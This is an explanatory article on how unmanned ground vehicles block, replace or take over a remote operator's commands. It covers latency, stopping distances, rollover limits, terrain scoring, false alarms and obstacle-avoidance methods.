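# Preemptive and fallback automatic control in unmanned ground vehicles: when autonomy overrides or takes over from a remote operator

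## Remotely operated ground vehicles and three ways automation takes control

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a ground vehicle with no one on board driving it. A person may drive it from elsewhere, its own software may drive it, or the two may share the work. UGVs include tracked bomb-disposal robots, carts that carry supplies to trenches, planetary rovers, and driverless taxis with a support worker in an office. The person who drives or supervises a UGV from elsewhere is its remote operator. Many UGVs can also act without the operator or against the operator's command, and the conditions under which they do so vary considerably between designs.

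The war in Ukraine has made UGVs ordinary equipment. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports the Defence Ministry's count of 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. Small attack drones have made the strip near the front too dangerous for trucks, so most of these missions are supply runs. Others bring back the wounded, scout, lay or clear mines, launch drones or attack. The figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* rise every month from January to August. Units log each successful mission and earn points that they can spend on equipment, so the total is a fair measure of how much the army uses the vehicles, but not of how often they fail. It also doesn't show how many missions involved any automatic control.

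### The vehicle, the link and the control station

A remote driving system has three parts. The vehicle carries cameras and usually other sensors, motors for the wheels and steering, and a computer that connects the sensors to the motors. The control station gives the operator a screen and a joystick, steering wheel or gamepad. The link connects the vehicle and the station by military radio, mobile-phone network, satellite or sometimes a fibre-optic cable that unreels behind the vehicle.

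Driving then becomes a loop. A camera takes a picture, which the vehicle's computer compresses and sends to the operator's station. The station decodes and displays it. The operator looks, decides and moves the stick, and the station transmits the stick's position to the vehicle's computer, which converts it into a steering angle and motor power. Every step takes time. Video also needs far more capacity than the few numbers for steering and speed, so a weakening link can ruin the picture while commands still get through.

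Designers choose how much the computer changes a command before it reaches the motors. In direct teleoperation, the vehicle carries out steering and speed commands unchanged. Anything more ambitious needs software that works out where the vehicle is and what is around it. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) gives a breakdown of that software that is still useful. Perception turns sensor data into a map of the surroundings. Navigation tracks the vehicle's position and tilt, generally by combining data from satellite positioning, motion sensors and wheel rotation. Planning chooses the destination, the route and the path for the next few moments, and a further layer turns the result into motor commands. An automatic override depends heavily on perception, because it cannot block a command to drive into a ditch that is missing from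 the map. A vehicle that only stops when it loses radio contact needs almost none of this software.

Remote drivers still do much of the driving on rough and unfamiliar ground, and wherever a commander or company wants a person to decide. In 2002, the Council's committee thought that even six minutes of unassisted driving in moderate to heavy traffic would be a major challenge for a UGV. Driverless taxis now do this on many city streets.

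### Why driving from a distance is hard

A driver in a cab can feel the seat tilt on a slope and the steering go light as the tyres lose grip, hear the engine note drop in soft ground, and turn to see what is beside the wheel. A remote operator working from a screen loses most of this information. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), a field evaluation of displays for driving full-size vehicles remotely, lists the problems as a restricted field of view, delay, no sense of the forces on the vehicle and no sound from its surroundings.

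Off the road, the operator often needs exactly the information that is missing. The National Research Council names hazards including rocks, trees, ditches, mud deep enough to trap a vehicle and slopes that can overturn it. Ditches are especially hard to see with a low camera, which may show only a thin dark line until the front wheels are nearly at the edge. A flat picture also hides how steep a bank is, and mud can look much like firm earth. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*, reported that two locals on bicycles stopped, found a rope and pulled the machine out.

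Remote operators also have to deal with latency, the delay between an event at the vehicle and its appearance to the operator, or between a command and its effect. Because of it, the operator always steers by a slightly out-of-date picture. The calculations here and later use an imaginary vehicle that travels at 5 m/s (18 km/h, a brisk cycling pace) and brakes at 3 m/s². Its operator has a round-trip latency of 0.3 s and a reaction time of 1.0 s. The vehicle covers 1.5 m during the latency and another 5 m during the reaction time, so it moves 6.5 m closer to whatever appeared in front of the camera before the brakes begin to work.

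Only the 1.5 m is due to the operator's distance from the vehicle, since a driver on board would also need time to react. A computer on the vehicle avoids most of both delays, which is the simplest argument for letting it brake.

A delay that keeps changing is worse than a small steady one, according to earlier research cited in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), a study of delays on short-range vehicle radio and mobile networks. A driver can learn to steer ahead of the delay only if it stays constant. Earlier experiments have also shown that driving gets measurably worse as the delay grows. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) follows up on that finding with a testbed that isolates the effect of late video on lane keeping, and reports a decline out of proportion to the delay.

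Sometimes the link fails completely because the vehicle is behind a hill or building, at the limit of its range, or being jammed. Link loss is a break in communication long enough that the operator cannot control the vehicle. A vehicle moving at 5 m/s travels ten metres without a driver during a two-second loss.

The vehicle's computer is not necessarily a better judge of terrain than the operator. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remote driving over rough ground, describes two separate estimates of whether terrain is passable. The operator's estimate comes from experience and a delayed, incomplete picture, while the vehicle's comes from its onboard sensors. The two can disagree, and either can be wrong. Software that judges by shape alone may treat a bush as an obstacle when a person would drive through it. Operators also differ from one another. Experienced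 operators better predict how the vehicle will behave on a given surface, while novices often rely on explicit feedback and drive cautiously, so two operators may disagree about whether the same slope is passable.

### What sets the automation off, and what happens if the operator does nothing

Three arrangements give the vehicle some power to act on its own. We can tell them apart by what triggers automatic control and what happens if the operator does nothing.

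Preemptive control is automation that blocks, replaces or changes an operator's command before it takes effect. The software intervenes when it classifies a command as dangerous in the current surroundings. The operator of the example vehicle can safely drive at full speed on an empty track, but if the sensors detect a ditch ahead, the software brakes. It does so even though the operator is present and the link works, and even if the operator is sure that there is no ditch.

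Fallback control is automation that acts because the operator has not responded or can no longer be reached. It does not depend on the operator sending a bad command. For example, if the same vehicle passes behind a hill and loses its link, after a set time it brakes to a halt or follows some other behaviour that its designers chose beforehand. People who work on self-driving cars often use "fallback" in the opposite sense. In both *Revisiting Direct Control* and *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, the fallback is the remote human, who steps in when the automation cannot handle a situation.

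Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the operator intervenes, even when nothing has gone wrong. The vehicle drives itself, or acts whenever its preset criteria are met, while the operator watches. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, lists the supervisor's jobs in their usual order: planning, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result.

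Management by exception is closely related to management by consent, in which the automation proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval. Both can show the operator the same plan on the screen. If the operator is looking elsewhere and doesn't respond, the automation keeps waiting under management by consent but goes ahead under management by exception.

| Arrangement | What triggers the automation | If the operator does nothing |
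|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | Nothing; it never acts on its own | The vehicle follows the controls as they stand |
| Preemptive control | A command that the software judges dangerous | The software still blocks or changes the command |
| Fallback control | No response from the operator, or link loss | The vehicle carries out a preset behaviour, such as stopping |
| Management by consent | The automation has an action to propose | The proposed action does not happen |
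| Management by exception | The automation's own plan or criteria | The action goes ahead |

An operator's silence could mean agreement, refusal, inattention or a failed radio link, so the designer must decide in advance how the vehicle will interpret it. Under management by consent, the vehicle treats silence as refusal, and under management by exception it treats silence as agreement. Under fallback control, it treats silence as a sign that nobody is driving. Preemptive control doesn't require interpreting silence, because the software is checking a command that the vehicle has already received.

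Treating an operator's silence as consent can go badly wrong. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), a review that deals mainly with drone aircraft, gives the example of the Patriot missile system in the Iraq war. The system operated by exception, giving its crews about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, and it shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The review points to confusing and often incorrect displays, poor training and people's tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. A supply cart is very different from a missile battery, but a veto with a time limit works the same way on both, and the automation's decision stands when the time runs out. Requiring consent has a drawback too, since every decision waits for a person, and a person in charge of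 several vehicles can run out of attention.

### Levels of automation and modes of teleoperation

Engineers have been trying to put such arrangements on a single scale for almost fifty years. The best-known attempt comes from work under water. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation. Later authors usually quote a shortened version. In the one that Chen and colleagues use, the levels run as follows:

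- At level 1 the computer offers no help.
- At levels 2, 3 and 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one.
- At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
- At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out.
- At level 7 it acts and then informs the human as necessary; at level 8 it does so only on request, and at level 9 only if its own program calls for it.
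- At level 10 it ignores the human.

Direct teleoperation is level 1. Cummings and colleagues place management by consent at levels 4 and 5 and management by exception at level 6. Level 6 suits a vehicle that announces a turn and allows five seconds for an objection. It suits continuous driving less well, because an operator can't veto each steering correction. Those corrections are closer to level 7, although the operator can still take over at any moment.

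Preemptive control fits the scale awkwardly because the ten levels assume that the computer makes the suggestion and any veto comes from the human, whereas in an override the software vetoes the human's command. During an intervention the vehicle is at level 7 or higher, since it acts first and the operator finds out afterwards, but it may be at level 1 for the rest of the drive. Fallback control changes level in much the same way. However, it is at level 6 if the vehicle sounds an alarm and then stops unless the operator responds within a few seconds.

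Feng and colleagues instead divide remote driving into four modes along a continuum. In direct teleoperation, the vehicle may mark hazards on the operator's screen but does not change the operator's commands. In safeguarded teleoperation, it checks each command and blocks dangerous ones, but does not infer what the operator wanted or find another path. In shared control, it helps produce the motion, for instance by handling the detailed driving while the operator indicates a direction. In supervised autonomy, it navigates while the operator sets goals and deals with exceptional cases.

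Preemptive control covers safeguarded teleoperation and the part of shared control in which the software alters the operator's commands. Supervised autonomy covers management by exception, as well as management by consent when the vehicle pauses to request approval. The survey is unclear about whether an operator can force a rejected command through. It leaves this to the individual design, but also describes the safeguards as boundaries that the operator cannot override. It is safer to assume that the answer depends on the design.

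The four modes don't include one for fallback control. They all describe how a vehicle and its operator divide the work, and losing the link removes the operator. This looks like a gap in the scheme, because a directly teleoperated vehicle, the most manual kind, needs a fallback most, since it has no driver without a link.

A single vehicle often combines several of these arrangements, and Feng and colleagues note that real systems shift authority with the terrain, the robot's abilities and the operator's workload. On a supply run, the example vehicle might drive itself along a familiar track while the operator watches, ready to step in. At a collapsed culvert it stops, proposes a way round and waits for approval. The operator rejects the proposal and steers manually toward a gap on the left, and the software cuts the speed as the wheels near the edge. When the video freezes and commands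 stop arriving, the vehicle brakes to a halt by itself. The operator has to remember which arrangement is in force throughout the trip, because if their attention lapses, the vehicle will keep driving on the track but stay stopped at the culvert.

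## How the vehicle judges that a command is dangerous

To judge whether an operator's command is dangerous, the software senses the surroundings, predicts where the command would take the vehicle, compares the prediction with a limit and decides whether to act. It repeats this cycle many times a second. *Unobtrusive and assistive obstacle avoidance for tele-operation of ground vehicles* (Zhang and Jasiobedzki, 2017) describes tests of a method of this kind on military tracked robots in cluttered spaces. The software checks whether a driving command is safe given the obstacles nearby, and adjusts it if not.

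The vehicle usually relies on cameras, an inertial sensor that measures tilt and acceleration, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, timed the sensors on a small prototype of a remotely driven wheelchair. A lidar scan took about 90 milliseconds to acquire, a camera frame about 48 and an inertial reading about 7.

The simplest prediction is that the operator will hold the controls where they are. Speed and steering angle then determine the curve the vehicle will follow. If the example vehicle has 1.5 m between its axles and its front wheels point 10° to the left, it follows a circle with a radius of 8.5 m. After 4.7 m of travel it is 1.3 m to the left of its original heading, so a post that was dead ahead may no longer be in the way. *How direct control enables safer teleoperation of autonomous vehicles* (Rosenzweig, 2021), by the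 founder of the remote-driving company Ottopia, describes a commercial system that computes the path this way, from the wheel position and speed, and brakes if an obstacle lies inside it. The prediction can be wrong even when the map is right, because an operator driving straight at a wall may be about to turn.

### Stopping distance and time to collision

The most basic limit is the distance in which the vehicle can still stop:

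stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The first term is the distance travelled before the brakes engage, and the second is the braking distance. At 5 m/s, with a deceleration of 3 m/s², the braking distance is 4.2 m for both the operator and the automation. The operator's 1.3 s of latency and reaction time adds 6.5 m, for a total of 10.7 m. The automation's 0.1 s delay adds only 0.5 m, for a total of 4.7 m, so it can wait until the vehicle is 6 m closer to the ditch and still stop before reaching it.

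The 6 m difference, or 1.2 s of driving, gives the operator time to act. If the software braked at 10.7 m, it would interrupt every deliberate approach to a ditch, a gate or a parked truck, including the many in which the operator was about to brake anyway. Braking at 4.7 m never interrupts an operator who brakes in time or turns away at 7 m, but it still stops the vehicle when the operator first notices the ditch at 8 m, too late to stop by hand.

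A delay of 0.1 s is optimistic, because the lidar that Chandra and colleagues timed would take nearly that long by itself, before any computing or braking. With a delay of 0.3 s, the automation needs 5.7 m, which still leaves 5 m of the advantage.

If the override triggers too late, the vehicle cannot stop in time. When it triggers 3 m from the edge, the vehicle rolls half a metre during the delay, brakes for 2.5 m and arrives at 3.2 m/s. That braking still helps if the hazard is a wall, because it removes 60% of the impact energy, but it does not keep the vehicle out of a ditch. Even triggering at 4.7 m leaves no margin, and it is enough only if the vehicle brakes as hard as the software assumes. If the software assumes dry ground and mud halves the braking, the vehicle reaches the edge at 3.5 m/s.

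| Speed and deceleration | Operator needs | Automation needs | Time to collision when automation must brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s, 3 m/s² | 3.3 m | 0.9 m | 0.4 s |
| 5 m/s, 3 m/s² | 10.7 m | 4.7 m | 0.9 s |
| 5 m/s, 1.5 m/s² (mud) | 14.8 m | 8.8 m | 1.8 s |
| 10 m/s, 3 m/s² | 29.7 m | 17.7 m | 1.8 s |

Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, which makes it useful when the obstacle is moving. If a person 4.7 m from the example vehicle walks toward it at 1.5 m/s, the time to collision drops from 0.9 to 0.7 s. Braking takes longer from a higher speed, however, so no single threshold in seconds suits every speed. A trigger at 0.9 s works at 5 m/s but is much too late at 10 m/s.

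A fixed distance has the same defect. Chandra and colleagues specify a stop when the lidar detects an obstacle within 50 cm in the direction of travel. With the example vehicle's brakes and a 0.1 s delay, 50 cm is enough to stop from about 1.5 m/s, a walking pace. That distance is reasonable for a wheelchair but too short for a supply cart at full speed.

Rosenzweig proposes marking two distances on the operator's screen, one at which the vehicle will brake by itself and a longer one at which the operator should start braking to avoid that. The longer distance allows for video delay and reaction time. For the example vehicle, the distances would be roughly 4.7 m and 10.7 m. Rosenzweig is describing his own company's product and gives no trial results, but the idea follows directly from the arithmetic.

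### Rollover

*Demonstrating HOUND* (Talia, Schmittle and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-tenth-scale off-road research car that prevents rollovers automatically because a remote operator can't feel one coming. The person watching is responsible for avoiding collisions.

A vehicle on the point of tipping satisfies a simple relation:

sideways acceleration / vertical acceleration = track width / (2 × height of centre of gravity)

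Both accelerations are what a sensor fixed to the body would measure, so they include gravity. Track width is the distance between the left and right wheels. With a track of 1 m and a centre of gravity 0.7 m up, the example vehicle has a limit of 0.71, which on level ground corresponds to a sideways acceleration of about 7 m/s². Sideways acceleration in a turn is speed² / radius, so at 5 m/s any turn tighter than 3.6 m would tip the vehicle, provided the tyres grip. On a 15° cross-slope, gravity already pulls it toward the downhill wheels, so an uphill turn at the same speed needs a radius of at least 6.8 m. The HOUND software uses the relation in reverse, computing from the current wheel speed the largest steering angle that keeps the car below the limit. It does this without a map or camera.

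Real vehicles are less stable than the formula implies. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy*, Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues (2026) worked with a light military buggy that had a track of 1.28 m and a centre of gravity 0.67 m up. The formula gives a limit of 0.95 times gravity, almost twice the measured limit of 0.51, so a designer who relied on it would have set the limit too high. The formula treats the vehicle as a rigid block, but springs and soft tyres let it lean outward in a turn, which probably explains much of the gap.

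Another weakness of the test is that it can miss a rollover on loose ground. Baxter and colleagues estimated the grip at their site at 0.4, so the tyres would slide before the sideways force reached 0.51. In their prediction model, a limit on sideways acceleration could therefore never trigger in ordinary cornering, but the buggy could still roll if a wheel hit a bank or a deep rut at speed. Watching for wheels that leave the ground causes false alarms instead, since wheels often do so harmlessly on rutted tracks.

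A vehicle can also judge its risk of tipping by calculating how far its centre of gravity would have to rise before it tipped. For the buggy in one study, this is about 26 cm on level ground. The study compared two planners, programs that steer a vehicle by themselves, in 9,900 simulated runs. Wherever the results clearly differed, the buggy rolled over less often with the newer planner, which used the height test and a model of the suspension. In 24 real runs with each planner, the older one failed once, when the buggy slid toward trees, and the newer one never failed. That is too few runs to show which planner is better.

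### Slope and traversability scores

On rough ground there may be no single obstacle to measure a distance to. Software can instead divide the map into small squares and give each a traversability score, an estimate of how hard it is to cross. Zuo, Prágr and colleagues (2026), in *ProTrav*, start from three measurements:

score = w₁ × slope / slope limit + w₂ × roughness / roughness limit + w₃ × step height / step limit

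The weights w add up to 1, and the limits depend on the robot. Roughness is how far the ground departs from a flat plane, and step height is the difference between the highest and lowest points in the patch. Suppose the limits are 30° for slope, 10 cm for roughness and 20 cm for step height, with equal weights. A patch with a 15° slope, 4 cm of roughness and an 8 cm step scores 0.43. One with a 6° slope, 2 cm of roughness and a 30 cm step scores 0.63, which is still below 1, although the vehicle can't climb the step. Zuo and colleagues use this average to choose between routes, and it is fine for that, but an override would also need a separate limit on each measurement.

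One study is mainly concerned with ground that the sensor hasn't properly seen. The usual method fits one best-guess surface, which can run smoothly across a hidden drop. The study's method generates many surfaces that all fit the lidar data, scores each one, and adds a penalty where the scores disagree. In simulation, a robot drove two routes beside a cliff whose edge was partly out of view. It fell in 8 of 10 runs on one route and all 10 on the other when it used the best-guess surface, but only once on each with the full penalty. The penalty mattered most on the harder route, where averaging the scores without it still led to ten falls. An override this cautious would also stop the vehicle for blind spots that hide no hazard.

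Speed complicates the danger score, because whether a ditch is dangerous depends on the command as well as the ground. *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) describes a vehicle that accelerated and jumped a ditch on the way to its goal. When the planner's settings simulated a slow vehicle, the vehicle steered around the same ditch. A safety system that usually responds to danger by slowing down could put the vehicle in the ditch if it braked late in the run-up.

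### Where the judgement goes wrong

All these tests can produce false interventions, which act against safe commands, and missed interventions, which let dangerous ones through. Adjusting a threshold to reduce one error makes the other more likely. *HALO* (2025), which describes the safety system of a driverless racing car, notes that a low detection threshold can make the car swerve for an obstacle that exists for a fraction of a second, while a high one can hide a real competitor. A middle setting makes both errors rarer but eliminates neither. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) reports the same trade-off with lidar on uneven ground, where one group of settings marked bumps as obstacles and the other accepted rocks as ground.

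Tall grass often triggers false alarms because it returns laser pulses much as a wall does. Jiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, measured the effect on a 1,277 m route that their robot drove five times. When its software judged the ground by shape alone, the robot covered 59.6% of the route by itself, but only 12.3% of the grassy stretch. People had to take over 11 times, including 8 times for ground the robot could have crossed.

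Jiao and colleagues then had the robot send lidar images of the blocked ground to GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model, when it found no path. The model estimated how hard the ground would be to cross. Takeovers fell to 3, all warranted: a closed gate, a fallen branch and a mannequin. The run took 65 minutes instead of 45. Querying the model is probably too slow for a braking decision due in under a second, but it might help decide whether to let the vehicle move again. The grass problem is still common in other systems. *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026) reports that its software cannot tell high grass from trees or rocks.

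Ditches cause the opposite error because the near edge hides all but the top of the far wall from a distant sensor. For a sensor 1 m above the ground and a ditch 1 m wide, the visible part is 9 cm deep from 10.7 m away and 21 cm deep from 4.7 m. At the operator's stopping distance, a ditch deep enough for the vehicle to fall into therefore looks like a shallow dip. This is another reason to use a late trigger, since more of the wall becomes visible as the vehicle travels the extra 6 m.

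Field robots have trouble even with kerbs. In *Air-Ground Collaboration with SPOMP* (2024), kerbs were the most common reason for a safety driver to take over, particularly when a robot approached from above and the drop looked like a mild slope. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025) also identifies failure to detect drops and small obstacles as a main bottleneck.

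Water and mud are even harder to judge because their shape may look safe. A flooded hole has a flat surface, and flat ground scores well. Zuo and colleagues had a similar problem on dry ground when their real robot started too close to a mound of loose soil and chose to drive up it. The slope was acceptable, but the soil offered little grip, which lidar could not detect, and the human supervisor stopped the run.

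Dust can make a vehicle detect an obstacle that isn't there. *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) reports that during tests in a tunnel, the vehicle treated its own dust cloud as a wall and tried to avoid it, but the cloud stayed a constant distance ahead. Dust and mist also reduce the number of real readings. In the worst condition that Chandra and colleagues tried, their lidar kept 76.6% of its usual forward readings on average. That is encouraging, although the count doesn't separate real readings from those caused by dust.

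Software that learns from examples makes different mistakes from software that judges terrain by its shape. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) compared several methods on a real robot. The shape-based method rejected passable grass and bushes until no path was left, while a learned method accepted a log as passable and drove into rocks hidden under leaves. The *STONE Dataset* (2026) contains both low plants that a robot can cross and bushes that it can't, so a label such as "vegetation" isn't enough to judge whether terrain is passable. On that benchmark, the predictions of four camera-based systems overlapped the correct three-dimensional map by only 24–27% on average. Matching a whole map is much harder than deciding whether to brake, so these scores don't measure how often braking decisions would be wrong, but they do suggest that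 cameras alone are an unreliable basis for an override.

### Why most interventions can be false

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it intervenes, because dangerous commands are rare. Suppose that 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the detector stops 99% of dangerous commands and 1% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 commands, it stops 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only about 9% of its 1,098 interventions are warranted.

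Catching every dangerous command would raise the share of flagged commands that are actually dangerous only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about half. The setting matters as much as the software. On a narrow ledge where 1 command in 10 is dangerous, 92% of the commands flagged by the original detector would be dangerous. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how operators will experience overrides unless the rate of dangerous commands on the route is also known.

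How often false alarms interrupt the operator also depends on what counts as one command. If the software checks the controls ten times a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means a needless intervention about every ten seconds, which nobody would tolerate. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the vehicle acts. Waiting for two more lidar scans delays the response by about 0.2 s, during which a vehicle moving at 5 m/s travels 1 m. Requiring repeated alarms works well against false detections that vanish in the next scan, but does little against grass, which is still there, or dust that keeps pace with the vehicle.

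Even if only 9% of stops are warranted, the override can still be worthwhile. There are about ten needless stops for each warranted one, so the average accident prevented must do more than ten times as much harm as a needless stop. That seems likely for a cart near a cliff, but for a cart under fire, stopping may be more dangerous than continuing. Stops can cause problems on Mars too. NASA's *Sols 2097-2099* describes how safety software ended one of the Curiosity rover's drives early, leaving it where the team lacked a good model of the surface and so could not safely use its arm.

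### When the operator and the vehicle disagree about the ground

Some false interventions happen because the operator knows something the sensors can't detect. *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025) gives the example of an automated car that stops for a smoking manhole cover because its software registers the smoke as an obstacle. The remote operator can recognise the smoke and approve a path straight through it.

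The vehicle sometimes has better information than the operator. Feng and colleagues point out that onboard sensors can detect early wheel slip from chassis vibrations that an operator would overlook. Operators who are unsure what the picture shows may also refuse ground that the software accepts, and they may dismiss a warning because they have crossed similar ground before. A heavy workload makes their judgement less consistent, and they rely on whatever is most noticeable on the screen.

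To put numbers on such disagreement, Feng and colleagues propose several measures, which they call preliminary. One is the share of the robot's risk estimates that the operator would find acceptable. Another is overall agreement between the two sets of judgements. A third looks only at the borderline:

threshold alignment = 1 − |operator's threshold − robot's threshold| / range

The alignment score cannot go below zero. If an operator accepts slopes up to 25°, the software accepts them up to 20°, and the range considered spans 20°, alignment is 0.75. Other measures cover how often the operator reads the robot's display correctly, how much tuning the software to one person helps, and how well the operator and robot perform the task together.

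The borderline measure looks the most useful for an override. Overall agreement can hide disagreement about doubtful ground, because most ground is obviously fine or obviously impassable. An operator and a vehicle that agree on 95 easy patches and disagree on all 5 doubtful ones score 95%, yet those five are where the software will step in. High agreement doesn't prove safety either, since both may mistake the same flooded hole for safe ground. None of the measures separately records who was right when the two disagreed, which a designer would need to know to decide whose judgement should prevail in different terrain, such as tall grass or the edge of a ditch.

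## How the vehicle blocks, replaces or adjusts a command

When the software classifies a command as dangerous, it has to send the motors something else. Designs differ in how much of the operator's command they keep. Automatic braking cancels the forward motion and lets the operator choose another command. Some systems from the 1990s take over speed and steering until the obstacle is behind the vehicle. Other systems keep the operator's general direction, or change the command only as much as safety requires. Blending, by contrast, mixes the automation's command into the operator's even when nothing is wrong.

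### Blocking the command

Automatic braking needs only the vehicle's speed and the distance to whatever lies ahead. If the distance is too short for that speed, the vehicle brakes and ignores the throttle. The operator can still steer, and should also be able to reverse, so that the vehicle can back away after stopping just short of a ditch.

*Robotic guarded motion system and method*, an Idaho National Laboratory patent, describes software that slows a robot gradually when an obstacle is near. On each pass through its control loop, the software sets a boundary around the robot, called the event horizon, at a distance proportional to the robot's current speed. If an obstacle is inside the boundary, the software reduces the speed by an amount proportional to the loop's duration, so the robot slows at the same rate regardless of how fast the computer runs. The boundary shrinks as the robot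 slows, so the robot can approach an obstacle slowly instead of stopping far away.

A boundary proportional to speed amounts to a fixed time to collision and has the same weakness. If its length is right for the example vehicle at 5 m/s, it is about half what is needed at 10 m/s and twice what is needed at 2 m/s.

Deciding when to release the brake is harder. Suppose a person walks in front of the example vehicle, which stops while the operator keeps the stick fully forward. If the brake releases as soon as the person has passed, the vehicle sets off at full throttle, perhaps before the delayed picture shows the operator that the path is clear. Requiring the operator to centre the stick first prevents this. On a slope above a ditch, the brake has to stay on for as long as the ditch is ahead, or the vehicle will roll into it. But holding the brake means that some false detections cause long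 delays. An obstacle that vanishes in the next scan delays the vehicle by a second or two, while tall grass can keep it parked until someone intervenes.

A speed override can also act before anything is in the vehicle's path. *Steering Action-aware Adaptive Cruise Control for Teleoperated Driving* (Schimpe, Majstorovic and Diermeyer, 2022) defines a safe state as one from which the vehicle can stop no matter how the operator steers. The software samples paths the vehicle might follow, picks the riskiest, and calculates a safe and comfortable speed profile for it. The operator keeps full control of the steering. In driving experiments with a one-tenth-scale vehicle, the method kept the vehicle safe when the operator's commands would have caused a collision.

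This protection makes the vehicle slower in narrow places. If the example vehicle had a metre of free space on each side, a sudden 20° swerve would take it into the wall after about 3 m. It could therefore go no faster than about 4 m/s, even if the operator were driving perfectly straight.

### Replacing the command

The automation can drive the vehicle clear of the obstacle instead of stopping it. Stopping leaves the obstacle in the way, and an operator with a poor view may not know which way is open.

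Krotkov, Simmons and colleagues (1996), in *Safeguarded Teleoperation for Lunar Rovers*, call their approach command fusion, although the rover follows only one source of commands at a time. The user drives in benign situations, and an onboard system overwrites the user's commands in hazardous ones. The system has to be on board because a radio signal takes about 2.6 s to reach the Moon and return, and the example vehicle would travel 13 m in that time at full speed.

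A safeguard like this depends on an accurate map and a fast reaction time, and the rover team worked on both. They doubled the accuracy of dead reckoning, which estimates position from the rover's own motion, and made the controller 18 times faster. To get around trouble merging the rover's maps, they also replaced a planner that evaluated individual paths with one that evaluated whole areas of ground.

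*Reflexive teleoperated control system for a remotely controlled vehicle* (Everett and Gilbreath, 1994), a US Navy patent, describes in much more detail how a replacement works. The operator sets a speed and a rate of turn on a keypad, and the vehicle carries sonar and near-infrared sensors. While the path is clear, a speed governor passes on the lower of the operator's speed and a safe speed proportional to the clear distance in the direction of travel. In a turn, the governor uses the shorter of the clear distances ahead and on the side the vehicle is turning toward. It reduces speed at once but increases it one step at a time.

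If the sensors detect an obstacle in the path, the software disables the operator's speed and turn commands and generates its own. The vehicle turns away from the obstacle, and the closer the obstacle lies to the operator's intended heading, the sharper the turn. When the obstacle is directly ahead, the vehicle turns in a direction the operator has chosen beforehand with a key. If obstacles block the whole front, the vehicle rotates on the spot until it faces a clear path.

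Once the path is clear, the software reduces the avoidance turn by one step on each pass through its loop, checking the sensors every time, until the vehicle is following the original command again. If another obstacle appears, the avoidance starts over. A new key press from the operator ends this gradual return early.

A manoeuvre of this kind can be safe but unwanted. In an example from the patent, the vehicle reaches a closed door at the end of a corridor, turns round and drives back the way it came. An operator who wanted to look at the door would have to halt the vehicle first. The patent also overstates the vehicle's ability to avoid ditches when it compares the vehicle to a horse, which avoids trees and ditches while the rider thinks about the route. Sonar and infrared sensors rely on reflections, and a ditch may reflect nothing back, so the software could easily treat it as open ground.

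### Steering around obstacles with virtual forces

The Navy design switches between the operator's command and its own. *Teleautonomous guidance for mobile robots* (Borenstein and Koren, 1990) describes a robot meant to pass control back and forth gradually. The robot follows the operator's general direction. When it meets an obstacle, it steers around it while keeping as close to that direction as it can. The aim was to let people steer robots quickly through cluttered places, even when they can't see the robots.

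The method treats obstacles as if they pushed on the robot. Koren and Borenstein explain the mathematics in a later paper, *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation* (1991). The software divides the surroundings into 10 cm squares and records how certain it is that each one contains an obstacle. Each occupied square then exerts a force:

push = constant × robot width² × certainty / distance²

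The software adds all these pushes to a constant pull toward the destination and turns the robot in the direction of the total. In remote driving, the pull is in the direction the operator chooses.

Suppose the operator's pull is 1 unit straight ahead, and an obstacle 2 m away at 45° to the left pushes back with 0.5 units. The sum points 29° to the right, so the robot starts to turn away. At 1 m and the same angle, the push is four times as strong, and the sum points 106° to the right, slightly backwards. The operator's influence fades smoothly as the robot nears the obstacle and returns smoothly as it moves away, so there is no single moment of handover.

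Koren and Borenstein, who invented the method, gave it up after using it extensively. They describe four faults that they consider inherent in virtual forces. A robot can get trapped in a dead end, where the pushes cancel the pull. It may fail to go through a doorway because the pushes from the two sides of the frame add up to a force pointing straight away from the opening. It can also weave from side to side along a wall, and it can weave more severely in a narrow corridor.

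The weaving comes from delay. By the time the robot has turned away from a wall, it is already further from the wall than the software assumed, so it turns too far and has to come back. For travel along an obstacle, the motion is stable only if

sensitivity × speed × (steering lag + time between updates) < 1

Sensitivity here means how much the commanded direction changes for each metre the robot moves toward or away from the wall. Koren and Borenstein tested this on CARMEL, a 125 kg robot with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. They programmed the obstacles into its map by hand to keep sensor noise out of the results. In a wide corridor, CARMEL adjusted smoothly where one wall jutted out. In a narrow corridor, the same disturbance made it swing wider and wider until it hit the wall.

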